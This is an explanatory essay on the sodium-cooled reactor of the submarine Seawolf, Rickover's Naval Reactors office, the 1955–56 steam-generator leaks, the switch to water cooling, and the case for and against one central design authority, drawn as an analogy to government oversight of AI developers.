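# The sodium-cooled Seawolf reactor and the dispute over central design control, from naval propulsion to AI

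## What naval reactors are and who decided their design

A naval reactor is a nuclear reactor that supplies the heat for a ship's engines. The first one to go to sea drove the American submarine Nautilus, which got under way in January 1955. Nuclear plants now power every submarine and aircraft carrier in the United States Navy. A single government office, Naval Reactors, has controlled the design of these plants since the late 1940s. For more than sixty years it has installed only one kind, the pressurized-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel.

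The submarine Seawolf, which began sea trials in January 1957, briefly used a reactor cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. Hyman Rickover, the naval engineer who led Naval Reactors, had already told the Atomic Energy Commission in November 1956 that he would replace it with a water-cooled plant like that of the Nautilus, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *SSN 575 (Seawolf)*. Critics have since charged that his office shut out other designs and made submarines larger and more expensive. Defenders credit the office's conservative approach to design for the fleet's reliability and safety. The dispute is relevant to artificial intelligence because a government could set up a similar office with authority over the companies that build AI systems.

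### How a reactor drives a submarine

Diesel engines need air, so submarines before the Nautilus ran their diesels on the surface, or just below it through a breathing tube, and switched to batteries when they went deep. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the Nautilus project, the best American submarines of 1948 could run fully submerged for about an hour. Diesel submarines spent less than 15 percent of their steaming time completely under water, compared with about 90 percent for nuclear submarines, whose engines need no air.

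The heat comes from the core, an assembly of metal fuel elements that contain uranium 235. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Control rods, made of a material that absorbs neutrons, slide between the fuel elements. Pulling them out starts the reaction, and pushing them in stops it.

Pumps push a coolant through channels in the reactor core, where it picks up heat, and then through the tubes of a boiler called the steam generator. Water around the tubes boils, and the steam spins a turbine that turns the propeller. A condenser then cools the used steam back to water, and another pump returns it to the boiler. The coolant and the water run in separate loops, with only the walls of the boiler tubes between them. The loops are separate because the coolant becomes radioactive in the core. A heavy shield encloses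 the coolant loop, while the steam loop stays clean, so the crew can work beside the turbine.

Some plants add a superheater, another set of tubes in which the coolant heats the steam further after it leaves the boiling water. Without a superheater, steam starts to form droplets as soon as it gives up heat in the turbine, and the droplets waste energy and wear the blades. Superheated steam carries more energy and stays dry for longer. Superheating works only if the coolant is much hotter than the boiling water.

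Hotter steam also gives more work for the same fuel. An engine can turn at most 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With a condenser at 300 kelvin (27°C), the limit is 40 percent for steam at 500 kelvin and 50 percent at 600. Real plants fall well short of these limits, but they too get more work from hotter steam, which is the main reason engineers of the 1940s considered coolants other than water.

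### Water and liquid sodium

A power reactor needs something to control its temperature, something to carry off the heat and, in most designs, something to slow the neutrons. Water can serve all three purposes, as Duncan (1990) points out in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, but sodium can serve only the first two.

Neutrons leave a split nucleus at very high speed, but slow neutrons are much more likely to split another uranium-235 nucleus. Water slows them until they have no more energy than the warm material around them, and they are then called thermal neutrons. Sodium hardly slows them, so the designers of the Seawolf's reactor surrounded the fuel with beryllium, a light metal that slowed them part of the way, to intermediate energies. The reactor therefore needed more uranium than a thermal reactor to produce the same power (Hewlett and Duncan, *Nuclear Navy*, 1974), and in those years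 the weapons program left little enriched uranium for other uses.

Sodium appealed to reactor designers because it could run hot without high pressure. It stays liquid to nearly 900°C at ordinary pressure and conducts heat far better than water. Water boils at 100°C at ordinary pressure, too cool to raise useful steam, so a water reactor needs high pressure and a thick steel vessel to keep its coolant liquid. Designers around 1950 also believed that bubbles in the core would make the reactor harder to control. Even under pressure, the water stayed cool by the standards of the day. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the turbine makers for the Nautilus had to return to steam requirements from some twenty years earlier and improve the old designs with newer materials. Because sodium is a metal, engineers also hoped to move it with electromagnetic pumps, which have no moving parts and so no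 shaft seals to leak.

However, sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and in a sodium-cooled submarine plant only the boiler tube walls separate the two. A small hole in a tube lets them react, whereas in a water-cooled plant it would only let water into water. This is why the leaks in the Seawolf's plant mattered so much. Sodium also solidifies below about 200°F (a little under 100°C), so the crew has to heat the pipes whenever the reactor is off.

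The sodium also becomes radioactive, because neutrons in the core turn some of it into sodium 24, which gives off very penetrating gamma rays. Sodium 24 has a half-life of about fifteen hours, so a sixteenth of it remains after sixty hours. A crew could not enter the reactor compartment of a sodium plant for repairs until many hours after shutdown. Hewlett and Duncan contrast this delay with the water plant.

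Water was also a risky choice of coolant in 1948. Nobody knew how fast hot water would corrode the inside of a reactor, or how much of it the radiation would break down into hydrogen and oxygen. Rickover had chosen zirconium for the core because it seemed to resist corrosion and, once separated from the similar metal hafnium, to absorb few neutrons. The only American producer of the pure metal made about eighty-six pounds of it in 1948 and charged between $135 and $235 a pound. In July 1950 Rickover authorized a plant at one of his laboratories with a planned output of 3,000 pounds a month, and it was running a little over twelve weeks later. The water reactor's later advantage in proven materials came partly from his office's spending.

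### The names of the reactors

The first two designs were named for the energy of their neutrons. The water-cooled type was the Submarine Thermal Reactor, and the sodium-cooled type was the Submarine Intermediate Reactor. A three-character code later replaced these names. The first letter stands for the kind of ship (S for submarine), the number is the designer's own model number, and the last letter stands for the designer (W for Westinghouse, G for General Electric). Each company numbered its own models, so the shared 2 in S2W and S2G does not mean the designs are related.

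| Name | Earlier name | Coolant | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1W | Submarine Thermal Reactor, Mark I | Water | Prototype in Idaho |
| S2W | Submarine Thermal Reactor, Mark II | Water | Nautilus |
| S1G | Submarine Intermediate Reactor, Mark A | Sodium | Prototype at West Milton, New York |
| S2G | Submarine Intermediate Reactor, Mark B | Sodium | Seawolf, until the end of 1958 |
| S5W | None | Water | Skipjack and many later classes |

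A naval reactor prototype is a complete propulsion plant on land, used to test a design before or alongside the ship's own plant. The S5W became the standard submarine reactor, and Duncan lists close to a hundred submarines that used it.

### The office, the Commission and the contractors

The Navy could not build a reactor on its own authority because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of reactor work, and ownership of the fuel, to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. In January 1948 Admiral Earle Mills, chief of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, proposed a joint office that would act for both the Navy and the commission. Rickover, then a captain, had helped draft the proposal. He had run the bureau's electrical section during the war and had led a small group of officers to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1946 to learn reactor technology.

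The Commission and its scientific advisers turned down the joint office. They wanted Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, to study gas, water and liquid metal as coolants and pick the most promising before anyone built a plant. Mills and Rickover answered that only building and running a reactor would show which coolant was best. They asked for parallel development, in which the government would pay for more than one approach at once until tests showed which worked, with at least two companies involved in case one failed. Critics accuse the office that grew out of this campaign of shutting out other designs.

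The campaign largely succeeded. Mills put Rickover in charge of the Navy's side in July 1948, and the Commission set up its own Naval Reactors Branch under him in 1949, according to the Naval Submarine League. The two halves worked as one office, and the naval half appears in Navy papers as Code 390 and, from July 1955, as Code 1500. Rickover could write to either agency in the name of the other, an advantage he had seen from the start. By November 1950 General Electric was developing a sodium plant and Westinghouse a water plant. Gas cooling had been dropped that summer because gas carries heat poorly and the reactor and boilers would have taken up too much of the hull.

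Westinghouse and General Electric each ran a government-owned laboratory. Westinghouse ran Bettis, near Pittsburgh, which existed for the Navy project. General Electric ran Knolls, in Schenectady, New York, where physicists were already designing a sodium-cooled breeder, a reactor meant to make more fuel than it uses. Electric Boat, a private shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, built both the Nautilus and the Seawolf. The Navy's own yard at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, had the experience to build them, but it answered to the bureau's regular managers, while a private yard could work under Rickover.

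Broadly, the Navy proposed a ship, a laboratory proposed a reactor to fit it, and Naval Reactors approved the design or sent it back. Congress funded the work through the Commission's budget and the Navy's. The Commission paid for reactor development and most of the cost of the prototypes. The Navy paid for the hulls and, after the first two submarines, the shipboard plants. Accounts of those first two plants differ slightly. Duncan says the Commission funded them, while the U.S. Naval Institute says the Commission authorized only the nuclear part of the Nautilus's plant and left the rest to the Bureau of Ships.

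### Central technical authority and lock-in

Naval Reactors is a central technical authority, a government office that approves or rejects its contractors' designs. Most government project offices of the time administered contracts and left technical choices to the companies, in the belief that officials should not second-guess the experts they had hired. Rickover instead staffed his office with engineers who could second-guess the contractors. In late 1957 the office had 126 people in Washington and no drawing boards or test equipment.

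It is hard to say how much of the reactor such an office designs itself. Hewlett and Duncan write that the staff could question and suggest but never give a direct order, because the contractor had to remain responsible for equipment that worked. They concede that the office sometimes chose a solution beforehand and rejected others until the contractor offered it. Duncan, writing alone sixteen years later, says more bluntly that Naval Reactors "decided and directed." Both books are government histories, and Rickover himself suggested the earlier one, though he did not see the manuscript until it was complete. Its admission that the office sometimes steered contractors toward a solution it had already chosen therefore deserves more trust than its praise.

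The design of the S1W's control rods shows how this method worked. Argonne had proposed moving the rods in two groups, using shafts and gears inside the pressure vessel. Rickover's staff distrusted the mechanism, but months of pressure on the laboratories produced no decision. In June 1951 he had three engineers from Bettis and three from the government side shut themselves in a conference room. After ten days of talk, they could discuss the problem on its merits. They concluded that the grouped drive would never be reliable, and Bettis switched to a separate motor for each rod.

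A similar meeting at Knolls broke down after a few sessions. Ralph Cordiner, the president of General Electric, regarded Rickover as one customer among many, while Rickover wanted a say in the engineering. The sodium reactor therefore came from the laboratory over which his office had less control. General Electric went on designing water-cooled naval reactors at Knolls for decades after Rickover dropped the sodium reactor, which suggests that he did not drop it to punish the company.

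Lock-in occurs when a technology stays in use because switching has become difficult or expensive, whether or not it is the best available. Every American naval reactor designed since the Seawolf's has used pressurized water. The office in charge may have compared the options afresh each time and found water best, or it may have been locked in. Determining which would require knowing what the rejected designs would have cost and how they would have performed.

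Did Naval Reactors wrongly close off alternatives that would have given the Navy cheaper or better submarines? And would a central technical authority over AI contractors also wrongly close off other ways of building AI?

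## The Seawolf's sodium-cooled reactor, from design to removal

The Seawolf's reactor grew out of a civilian project, the sodium-cooled breeder at Knolls, which General Electric also expected to generate electricity. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the company to work first on Hanford, the plant in Washington State that made plutonium for bombs, and then on the breeder. The Navy wanted the same people to work on a submarine reactor. Harry Winne, who negotiated for General Electric, replied in June 1948 that the company lacked the staff for both, and that dropping the breeder would dishearten scientists who hoped to show a peaceful use for atomic energy. In July the Commission urged him to shift as much of the Navy work as possible to the breeder, according to Hewlett and Duncan.

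The breeder then ran into a problem of physics. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, one of which must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. To breed, the reactor must on average use more than one of the others to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which is new fuel. Few neutrons are left to spare, because some escape and the coolant or structure absorbs others. A neutron can also enter a uranium-235 nucleus without splitting it, which wastes both the neutron and the nucleus. This happens more often at intermediate energies than at very high or very low ones. By early 1949 General Electric's managers knew that their intermediate-energy reactor had little chance of breeding. Hewlett and Duncan blame fragmentary data on nuclear reactions rather than the company's engineering.

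Rickover still wanted General Electric as his second contractor, but he feared that the company would always put the breeder ahead of the Navy's needs. A study that Knolls finished in April 1949 confirmed his fears. It proposed putting an experimental steam plant aboard a surface ship, running it on an ordinary boiler, and installing the reactor later. The whole project would take almost ten years and cost $54 million, but Rickover hoped to have a nuclear submarine ready for sea by January 1955.

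In February 1950 General Electric sent the Commission a summary report on the breeder that lacked the details needed to judge the reactor. Kenneth Kingdon, a physicist and the technical director at Knolls, could not assure Rickover that the breeder would be a useful prototype for a ship. In March the Commission's general manager refused to authorize construction. General Electric then assigned about a hundred people, roughly half the technical staff at Knolls, to work for Hanford and moved the rest to the submarine project. The Commission accepted the arrangement on April 12.

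Rickover later gave Congress a simpler explanation. *Seawolf Tries Sodium* (Davis, 2017) reports that he testified in 1957 that the civilian reactor had run into budget trouble and became a Navy project so that the work could continue. Hewlett and Duncan, who had the Commission's files, give more weight to the reactor's failure to breed fuel. Either way, the Seawolf got a sodium-cooled reactor largely because the second contractor was already designing one and had staff who knew the metal.

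### What the designers expected from sodium

Sodium's main attraction was that it could produce hot steam while staying at low pressure. The hotter steam was expected to give more miles from the same fuel, and the low pressure to allow a lighter, cheaper reactor vessel and pipes. The plant had superheaters to take advantage of the heat.

Electromagnetic pumps were another attraction. An alternating magnetic field induces a current in the liquid metal and pushes it along the pipe, much as an electric motor turns its rotor. According to Davis, these pumps drew a quarter of the power that the water plant's main coolant pumps needed. They seem to have worked well. Loewen (2012), in *The USS Seawolf Sodium-Cooled Reactor Submarine*, describes a 28-page Navy manual for them that calls for no lubrication. Loewen, an engineer at GE Hitachi, was working on a sodium-cooled reactor when he gave this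 talk, so he had a reason to speak well of the Seawolf's.

The saving in fuel was less certain, even if every part of the Seawolf's plant worked. The same neutron energies that kept the breeder reactor from producing more fuel than it used also made the submarine reactor use uranium less efficiently. According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's page on the plant, *S1G/S2G Liquid Sodium Reactor*, this loss would offset the gain from hotter steam.

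### A prototype and a ship at the same time

In August 1950 Rickover's office drew up a schedule for both reactors. Westinghouse would finish its water-cooled prototype in December 1951, and General Electric would finish its sodium-cooled prototype, the S1G, in June 1953. The two submarines would follow in August and November 1954. By then it was clear that the water plant would be ready first, so it went to the first hull, the Nautilus, and the sodium plant to the second.

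Rickover wanted to start building the ship before the prototype had run. He had the plant on land laid out as it would be inside a submarine, so that the shipyard could begin work from the same design. If the prototype revealed a fault early enough, the yard could correct it in the ship. This method, which Hewlett and Duncan call concurrent development, saved years on the Nautilus, but it also meant that a fault in the prototype might be found only after the ship was built.

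The Seawolf was built at the same time as her prototype reactor, the S1G, so problems with the design were discovered late. Electric Boat laid the submarine's keel on September 7, 1953. Six months later, workers moved the prototype's section of hull into its building at West Milton, a steel sphere 225 feet across. The prototype was not ready to operate until the spring of 1955. Electric Boat launched the Seawolf on July 21 of that year, and the prototype's steam generators began to leak the same month.

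### Two walls and a third fluid

To keep the sodium away from the water, General Electric's engineers made each tube of the steam generator with two walls and filled the narrow gap between them with mercury.

Heat passed from the sodium through one wall, across the mercury and through the other wall into the water. Mercury, a liquid metal, conducted heat much better than gas would have, though gas could also have kept the sodium and water apart. The mercury also revealed leaks. A crack in the wall on the sodium side let traces of mercury into the sodium, and a crack in the wall on the water side let steam into the mercury. In either case the other wall still separated the sodium from the water, and the operators had a warning before it failed.

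The double tubes made the plant harder to build, since every tube had two walls to make and test, and there was a third fluid to handle. Valves and pumps needed similar precautions, while a water-cooled plant needed neither these precautions nor double tubes.

Sometime between the prototype's leaks and the summer of 1956, the engineers replaced the mercury in the ship's steam generators with an alloy of sodium and potassium. Mercury does not react with water, but the alloy does, much as sodium does. With the alloy in the gap, a crack in the water-side wall alone was enough to bring water into contact with a reactive metal.

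### The leaks of 1955 and 1956

The prototype began well. In June 1955 it ran at full power for the equivalent of more than 2,000 miles, nearly matching the water-cooled prototype's earlier simulated Atlantic crossing. A few weeks later, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission watched at West Milton as a generator coupled to the plant sent electricity into the local grid, the first commercial distribution of nuclear power. Loewen says the sailors named the machine the "Publicity Turbine."

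In July mercury appeared in the sodium, which meant a steam generator tube had cracked on the sodium side. By the end of the summer every superheater had leaked as well. The operators could bypass the superheaters and accept less power, but the plant had two steam loops, so bypassing a steam generator meant losing half the plant. Knolls plugged the leaks by January 1956, and the prototype ran on both loops for the first time in six months.

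By then the Seawolf's schedule left no time to replace the equipment before her first trials, so she went ahead with steam generators and superheaters of a kind that had already failed on land. They performed well in low-power runs in June and July 1956. On August 19, with the ship tied up at Groton, the crew took the reactor to full power. The sodium-potassium alloy leaked, two cracks opened in the steam piping, and a superheater began to leak.

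Hewlett and Duncan attribute the damage to stress corrosion, which the alloy had made worse. In stress corrosion, a chemical that would do little harm to unstressed metal cracks metal under tension. Sodium and potassium react with water to produce hydrogen and caustic, a strong alkali that attacks hot stainless steel in this way, so a small leak can lead to more leaks.

Engineers later disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen this. Loewen says that the superheaters were made of type 347 stainless steel and that General Electric's planners missed reports by the Naval Research Laboratory on how sodium damaged it. Captain W. D. Roseborough, who was the submarine design officer in the Navy's Bureau of Ships, recalled in an article for the Naval Submarine League that very little was known about caustic stress corrosion when the equipment was designed. Both men thought a better choice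 of material would have cured the problem. Rickover himself had warned of such surprises in a handbook on liquid metals that his office sponsored, writing that many applications of good design practice had "proved dead wrong" and that only thorough testing would show which.

In the spring of 1957 Rickover described the repair to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the reactor program. He said that finding and correcting one small leak had taken three months of work around the clock. Workers had plugged enough tubes to put about 10 percent of the heat-exchanger capacity out of use, and bypassing the superheaters reduced power by roughly another 10 percent. He said the ship could still make about 90 percent of her speed.

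These figures are consistent, because the power needed to drive a submarine rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A submarine with 80 percent of its power should therefore reach about 93 percent of its full speed, the cube root of 0.8. The Seawolf lost little speed, but without its superheaters it lost part of the steam advantage that had made sodium attractive.

### How long a crew had to wait

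A small leak could take three months to repair, partly because the sodium was so radioactive. The fraction of a radioactive substance that remains after a time t is (1/2)^(t/T), where T is its half-life. Its activity therefore falls to a thousandth after log₂(1000), or about ten, half-lives. Rickover gave the half-life of sodium-24 as 14.7 hours, so this takes about six days.

The strongest radioactivity in a water-cooled plant comes from a form of nitrogen that is made when neutrons strike oxygen nuclei. Rickover gave its half-life as about eight seconds, so its radioactivity falls to a thousandth of its initial level in about 80 seconds.

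| Time after shutdown | Sodium 24 remaining | Short-lived activity remaining in water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Nearly all | 0.6 percent |
| 1 day | 32 percent | None |
| 3 days | 3 percent | None |
| 6 days | 0.1 percent | None |

The sodium was also much more radioactive to begin with. Rickover told the committee that it became 30,000 times as radioactive as water. If he was comparing the two at shutdown, the sodium needed almost fifteen half-lives, or nine days, to fall to the water's starting level.

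The comparison slightly overstates water's advantage, because hot water also carries tiny particles of corroded metal through the core, where they become radioactive. These particles stay radioactive much longer than the nitrogen and settle in pipes and pumps, so a crew could not enter a water plant's reactor compartment 80 seconds after shutdown. They could still reach the equipment the same day, while a submarine with a broken sodium plant might have to wait most of a week at sea before anyone could look at the fault.

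Testing a repair by running the reactor at power made the sodium radioactive again, so if the leak was still there, the yard had to wait another six days before the next attempt. Three months would allow at most fifteen attempts, even if the repairs took no time. The yard also had to keep the pipes hot throughout.

### The decision of November 1956

In early November 1956, Rickover gave the Commission his reasons for replacing the reactor. He called sodium-cooled systems "expensive to build, complex to operate," "susceptible to prolonged shut down as a result of even minor malfunctions," and difficult and slow to repair. Hewlett and Duncan write that the leaks were an important factor, but that he gave more weight to these limitations, which he thought were inherent in sodium.

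These complaints all concern money and reliability. When Rickover spoke to Congress a few months later, he emphasized danger more. He said sodium might have advantages for power stations on shore but was "too dangerous for a ship." Davis takes safety to have been his main objection. Rickover may have held both views all along, but they have different implications for sodium's future. Better steel and more experience might have made a sodium plant reliable, but sodium would still have reacted with water.

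Rickover also decided quickly. By late November, three months after the full-power run of August 19, he had chosen to remove the plant. The yard was still repairing it or had only just finished, and the Seawolf had not yet gone to sea. Roseborough made the same complaint in his article for the Naval Submarine League, saying that Rickover had decided at the height of the trouble and that the engineers had then solved it. Roseborough overstates their success when he says that design changes had eliminated the leaks. The ship sailed with plugged tubes and without her superheaters, and Hewlett and Duncan call the repairs makeshift.

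Rickover left the sodium plant in place at first. He planned to run the ship on it until the new plant was ready and to keep the prototype running as technical support.

### Two years at sea on sodium

The Seawolf finished her first sea trials, at reduced power, in February 1957, and the Navy commissioned her on March 30. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seawolf II (SSN-575)*, she then made a training cruise off Bermuda and two voyages to Key West before crossing the North Atlantic in September for a NATO exercise. She surfaced off Newport, Rhode Island, on September 25 after 6,331 miles without a stop, and the next day she took President Eisenhower for a short cruise.

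The Seawolf began her best-known voyage on August 7, 1958, when she submerged for sixty days. She surfaced on October 6 after covering 13,761 nautical miles. The Navy was about to send submarines with Polaris missiles on patrols of the same length and wanted to know how a crew would live under water for two months. The voyage showed that the sodium plant could run that long without stopping, but it did not test the plant very hard. The ship averaged only 9.6 knots, about half her top speed under water. Propulsion power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so she needed only about an eighth of her full power.

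The Seawolf steamed a total of 71,611 miles with its sodium-cooled reactor on a single load of fuel. The Nautilus's first core had lasted 62,000 miles. The figures are hard to compare because the ships ran at different speeds and the sodium core held more uranium for the same power. But the Seawolf's plant plainly worked over long distances.

Davis, a former Navy reactor operator, adds that nobody entered the ship's reactor compartment in about two years of running on sodium. Roseborough recalled something similar. Critics of Rickover's decision can fairly cite this record, because the long wait for the sodium to decay matters only when something inside the compartment needs attention. But two years is short for a submarine, and the record covers only one ship, with its most troublesome parts bypassed, so it does not show how often a fleet of such ships would have needed repairs that took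 a week to begin.

The Seawolf returned to Electric Boat on December 12, 1958, where the yard replaced the sodium plant with a water-cooled plant of the Nautilus type. The new plant fit because the reactor compartment was far larger than the sodium plant needed. The designers had made it that size to keep the hull's diameter and strength, and there is no sign that they had a second reactor in mind. The submarine went back into commission on September 30, 1960, almost twenty-two months after its return to the yard.

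### What Rickover did with the prototype and the spare core

In early 1957, the Navy could still have gone back to sodium. It had a submarine with a sodium plant, a prototype on land that could train crews and test repairs, and a spare core, all of which were gone within a few years.

In March 1957 Rickover told Congress that he would shut down the prototype, which he had described in November as support for the ship. Workers later removed it completely. Its steel sphere was reused for the D1G, a water-cooled prototype for a destroyer's reactor, and another water-cooled prototype, the S3G, also took its place at West Milton. Reusing the expensive building made sense, but anyone who wanted to test another sodium plant would have needed a new place for it.

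The decision to scrap the spare core is harder to explain. As the Seawolf's fuel ran down, Roseborough recommended that the Navy refuel her with the spare core. He estimated that this would take three months, while the conversion would take twenty-one. The Navy badly needed nuclear submarines as targets for training its anti-submarine forces, and it had very few. But Rickover had already ordered General Electric to cut up the core, which was worth a million dollars, and recover its uranium. According to Davis, this happened sometime in 1957, when the ship still had more than a year of sodium service ahead of her.

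Roseborough wrote long afterward, and the three-month figure is his own estimate. The conversion did take about as long as he says, so with the spare core the Navy could probably have run the ship for another year and a half before it had to rebuild her. It would also have learned how a sodium plant behaved on a second load of fuel.

Rickover ordered the core destroyed before the trial was over, which removed the cheapest way of continuing it. There was a case for the order. Enriched uranium was valuable, and he had no further use for a reactor he considered dangerous. Refuelling would also have kept a special group of engineers and suppliers busy with one submarine.

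### Why the sodium plant lost

The properties of sodium explain part of the outcome. Engineers could not shorten the half-life of sodium 24 or stop the metal from reacting with water, and these limits account for the double-walled tubes and much of the repair time. The leaks, however, came from cracked steel, and a different alloy or design might have prevented them.

Rickover and his staff knew of these properties in 1950, and he went ahead with the prototype and the ship anyway, so the properties don't explain why he later changed his mind. By 1956 he had learned how troublesome they were in a working plant and that a water plant could do the job.

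Rickover's staff put much of the blame on Knolls. They said its physicists had come to do research and treated the prototype as an experiment rather than as the model for a ship. General Electric had hired an experienced electrical engineer, William Milton, as general manager in 1950, but Kingdon kept control of research and from 1951 reported to a different vice-president. Rickover's project officer complained in January 1952 that his office and the laboratory were "not working as a team." Milton resigned that May, and relations improved somewhat under his successor.

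Some of the Knolls staff thought that the constant criticism from Washington meant the Navy did not really want their submarine. General Electric ran the laboratory as it did because it wanted to keep a broad research team that could work on civilian power, whereas Rickover wanted engineers who worked for him alone. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that Knolls eventually became a highly effective engineering laboratory, but that this took great effort from both sides.

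The laboratory's later work supports Rickover's staff. Knolls was also slow to develop a water-cooled reactor, so sodium cannot be the only reason for the S1G's delays. In 1953 Knolls took on another submarine plant, which became the water-cooled S3G. Two years later the design was still mostly on paper, and Rickover considered giving the project to Bettis, Westinghouse's laboratory. He kept it at Knolls partly because he wanted Westinghouse to have a competitor in water reactors. The S3G prototype first ran in August 1958, after Electric Boat had launched the first submarine to use the S5W, a newer reactor from Bettis.

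But the schedule of 1950 suggests that people have made too much of the laboratory's slowness. It already placed the sodium prototype eighteen months behind the water prototype, because General Electric had started later. The actual gap was a little over two years, about half a year more than planned, and Knolls had more new problems to solve. The schedule put the two ships three months apart, but the Nautilus went to sea two years before the Seawolf. The original plan for the Seawolf was never very realistic, because it allowed only seventeen months between the completion of the prototype and that of the ship, compared with thirty-two for the Nautilus.

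The success of the Nautilus made the sodium plant unnecessary. Hewlett and Duncan write that if her plant had failed, the Navy would have had to solve the Seawolf's steam generator problems. The Navy had put up with a lot of trouble on the Nautilus herself when it had no alternative. During tests before she went to sea, a small steam pipe burst because someone had installed seamed pipe instead of the seamless pipe specified. Nobody could tell which of her other pipes had the same fault, so the yard replaced all of the suspect steel piping. According to Roseborough's Naval Submarine League article, this took almost four months of work around the clock and cost $4 million.

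The Nautilus lost more time to her defective pipe than the Seawolf did to the leak of August 1956, yet nobody proposed giving up water cooling. Defective pipe could turn up in any plant, and replacing it ended the problem, whereas leaks between sodium and water would remain a danger for as long as the ship used sodium. The Navy's alternatives had also changed. In 1954 it had no other nuclear plant close to ready, but in 1956 it had the Nautilus's water-cooled plant, which had been at sea for more than a year.

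The Navy had also begun to commit to water-cooled reactors before the Seawolf's full-power run. Of the new submarine reactors on Rickover's list at the end of 1955, all those with a chosen coolant used water. In January 1956 the Chief of Naval Operations asked Congress for six more nuclear submarines, all with the water-cooled S5W. At that point, seven months before the Seawolf's pipes cracked, no successor to its sodium plant was in design.

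The success of the Nautilus therefore seems to have decided the choice of water over sodium. Sodium's drawbacks gave Rickover good reasons to choose the plant that already worked, and slow progress at Knolls let him choose before the sodium plant had been to sea. Loewen's claim that superheater trouble led to the standard water plant overstates the effect of the leaks. Without them, the Seawolf might have kept her sodium plant longer, but the next submarines would still have used water.

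### Was the design suppressed?

The sodium-cooled reactor can hardly be called suppressed. The government paid for a full prototype, a submarine and a spare core, and then operated the reactor for 71,611 miles, a trial few rejected designs get. Rickover had done more than anyone to arrange it. The Commission's 1948 plan was to study the coolants at Argonne first, and under that plan sodium might never have been tried outside the laboratory.

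The charge is stronger against what he did after November 1956. He chose to remove the plant before it had been to sea, and nothing in its two years of service could have changed the result, because he had the spare core cut up in the first year. Nobody built a second sodium plant with better steel in its superheaters. But Bettis kept improving the fuel for the Nautilus's water-cooled reactor, whose third core lasted 140,000 miles, more than twice as far as its first. The Navy compared an early sodium plant with a water plant that was already improving, then stopped working on sodium.

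Settling on one kind of plant was a normal way to end a competition, and it saved the cost of supporting two. But the Navy never learned what a second sodium plant could have done. The Soviet navy later sent submarines to sea with reactors cooled by a different liquid metal. Those reactors offer some evidence about that kind of plant, but they don't show whether General Electric could have fixed the Seawolf's leaks.

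## The case for one conservative design authority

Rickover made his best-known argument for proven designs in *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors*, an editorial published in the *Journal of Reactor Science and Technology* in June 1953. By then the Nautilus's land prototype had been running for about two months, and nobody had operated a sodium-cooled submarine plant. Writers sometimes date the editorial to 1970, when the text appeared in the record of a congressional hearing.

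Rickover contrasted "academic" reactors with "practical" ones, though both descriptions could fit the same reactor before and after someone tries to build it. An academic reactor is simple, small, cheap and light. It needs little development, will use off-the-shelf parts, and is not being built. A practical reactor is large, heavy, complicated and expensive. Its builders are behind schedule and are spending immense effort on apparently trivial problems, especially corrosion.

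Rickover argued that a design mistake can be erased on paper but not in a half-built plant. He added that officials hear mostly from the designers of academic reactors, who have time to write reports and speak confidently because they are "innocently unaware of the real but hidden difficulties of their plans."

Officials have good reason to distrust any comparison between a working plant and a proposed one, because engineers know the working plant's faults but nobody has found the proposed plant's yet. But this distrust does not justify refusing to build the proposed plant. The Nautilus's reactor existed only on paper in 1948, when Rickover himself was calling for parallel development.

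Rickover did not prefer water-cooled reactors for every purpose. In April 1957, five months after he decided to remove the Seawolf's sodium plant, a congressman asked which reactor he would choose to work on for civilian power. He answered "Gas cooled," according to the Naval Submarine League. His defenders can fairly say that he chose water because it suited a warship.

### Why the margin has to come first

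In May 1979, two months after the Three Mile Island accident, a House subcommittee asked Rickover how Naval Reactors kept its plants safe. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, replied that any advanced technology has effects that nobody foresees, so the designer must leave a margin for them from the beginning. If the basic design lacks that margin, engineers add equipment to compensate. This complicates the plant, which reduces the margin further and makes the plant less reliable.

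He therefore designed for the worst credible conditions instead of the average or probable ones. A power station can shut down and let the rest of the grid carry the load, but a submarine has only its own plant. Naval reactors also have to change power faster than civilian ones and survive much greater shocks.

Rickover said he had often reviewed proposals for smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors. In his opinion, every one of them sacrificed sound engineering for better theoretical performance and would have been unsafe in a warship. He used radiation shielding to show the danger of saving weight. Removing 100 tons of it from a typical submarine would make the ship only 2 percent lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation. The dose rises exponentially as layers of shielding come off because each layer stops roughly a fixed fraction of the radiation that reaches it.

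The example is convincing about shielding but is weak evidence about reactor types, since a sodium-cooled or gas-cooled plant needs a shield too. Rickover was also defending his own decisions.

### The written principles

As he left office in 1982, Rickover gave Congress a list of eleven engineering principles, which Duncan reprints. Rickover had explained many of them in his 1979 testimony, and the reasons for the others follow from the conditions of service at sea.

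| Principle | Reason |
|---|---|
| Do not commit ships and crews to untried systems | A fault discovered at sea endangers the crew and the mission |
| Provide enough redundancy | Equipment will fail, and a failure must not damage the ship or her crew |
| Minimize the operator action needed in expected changes of power | Operators can then respond better to unusual ones |
| Keep systems simple enough for direct control by operators | The plant depends less on automatic equipment |
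| Use only materials proven in similar service | They leave more room for error in buying, making and maintaining parts |
| Require suppliers to run accelerated life tests on critical parts | Engineers see years of wear before the part goes to sea |
| Test new reactor designs in a land prototype of the same design | Engineers can find and correct faults before the ship's plant runs |
| Train operators on working reactors, not simulators | Operators learn how a real plant behaves before they join a ship |
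| Confirm designs with analysis, full-scale models and tests | Each method can reveal faults that the others miss |
| Inspect throughout manufacture and accept only what meets the specification | Inspectors can catch defects that a finished part would hide |
| Concentrate on preventing accidents, not just coping with them | Emergency systems and procedures may also fail |

None of the eleven principles specifies a coolant. Rickover's similar list of 1979 includes ordinary water, but as an example of conservative design. Industry had long used it, engineers knew its properties, and its radioactivity was short-lived. Water was therefore his application of the principles, and different facts could have led him to another coolant.

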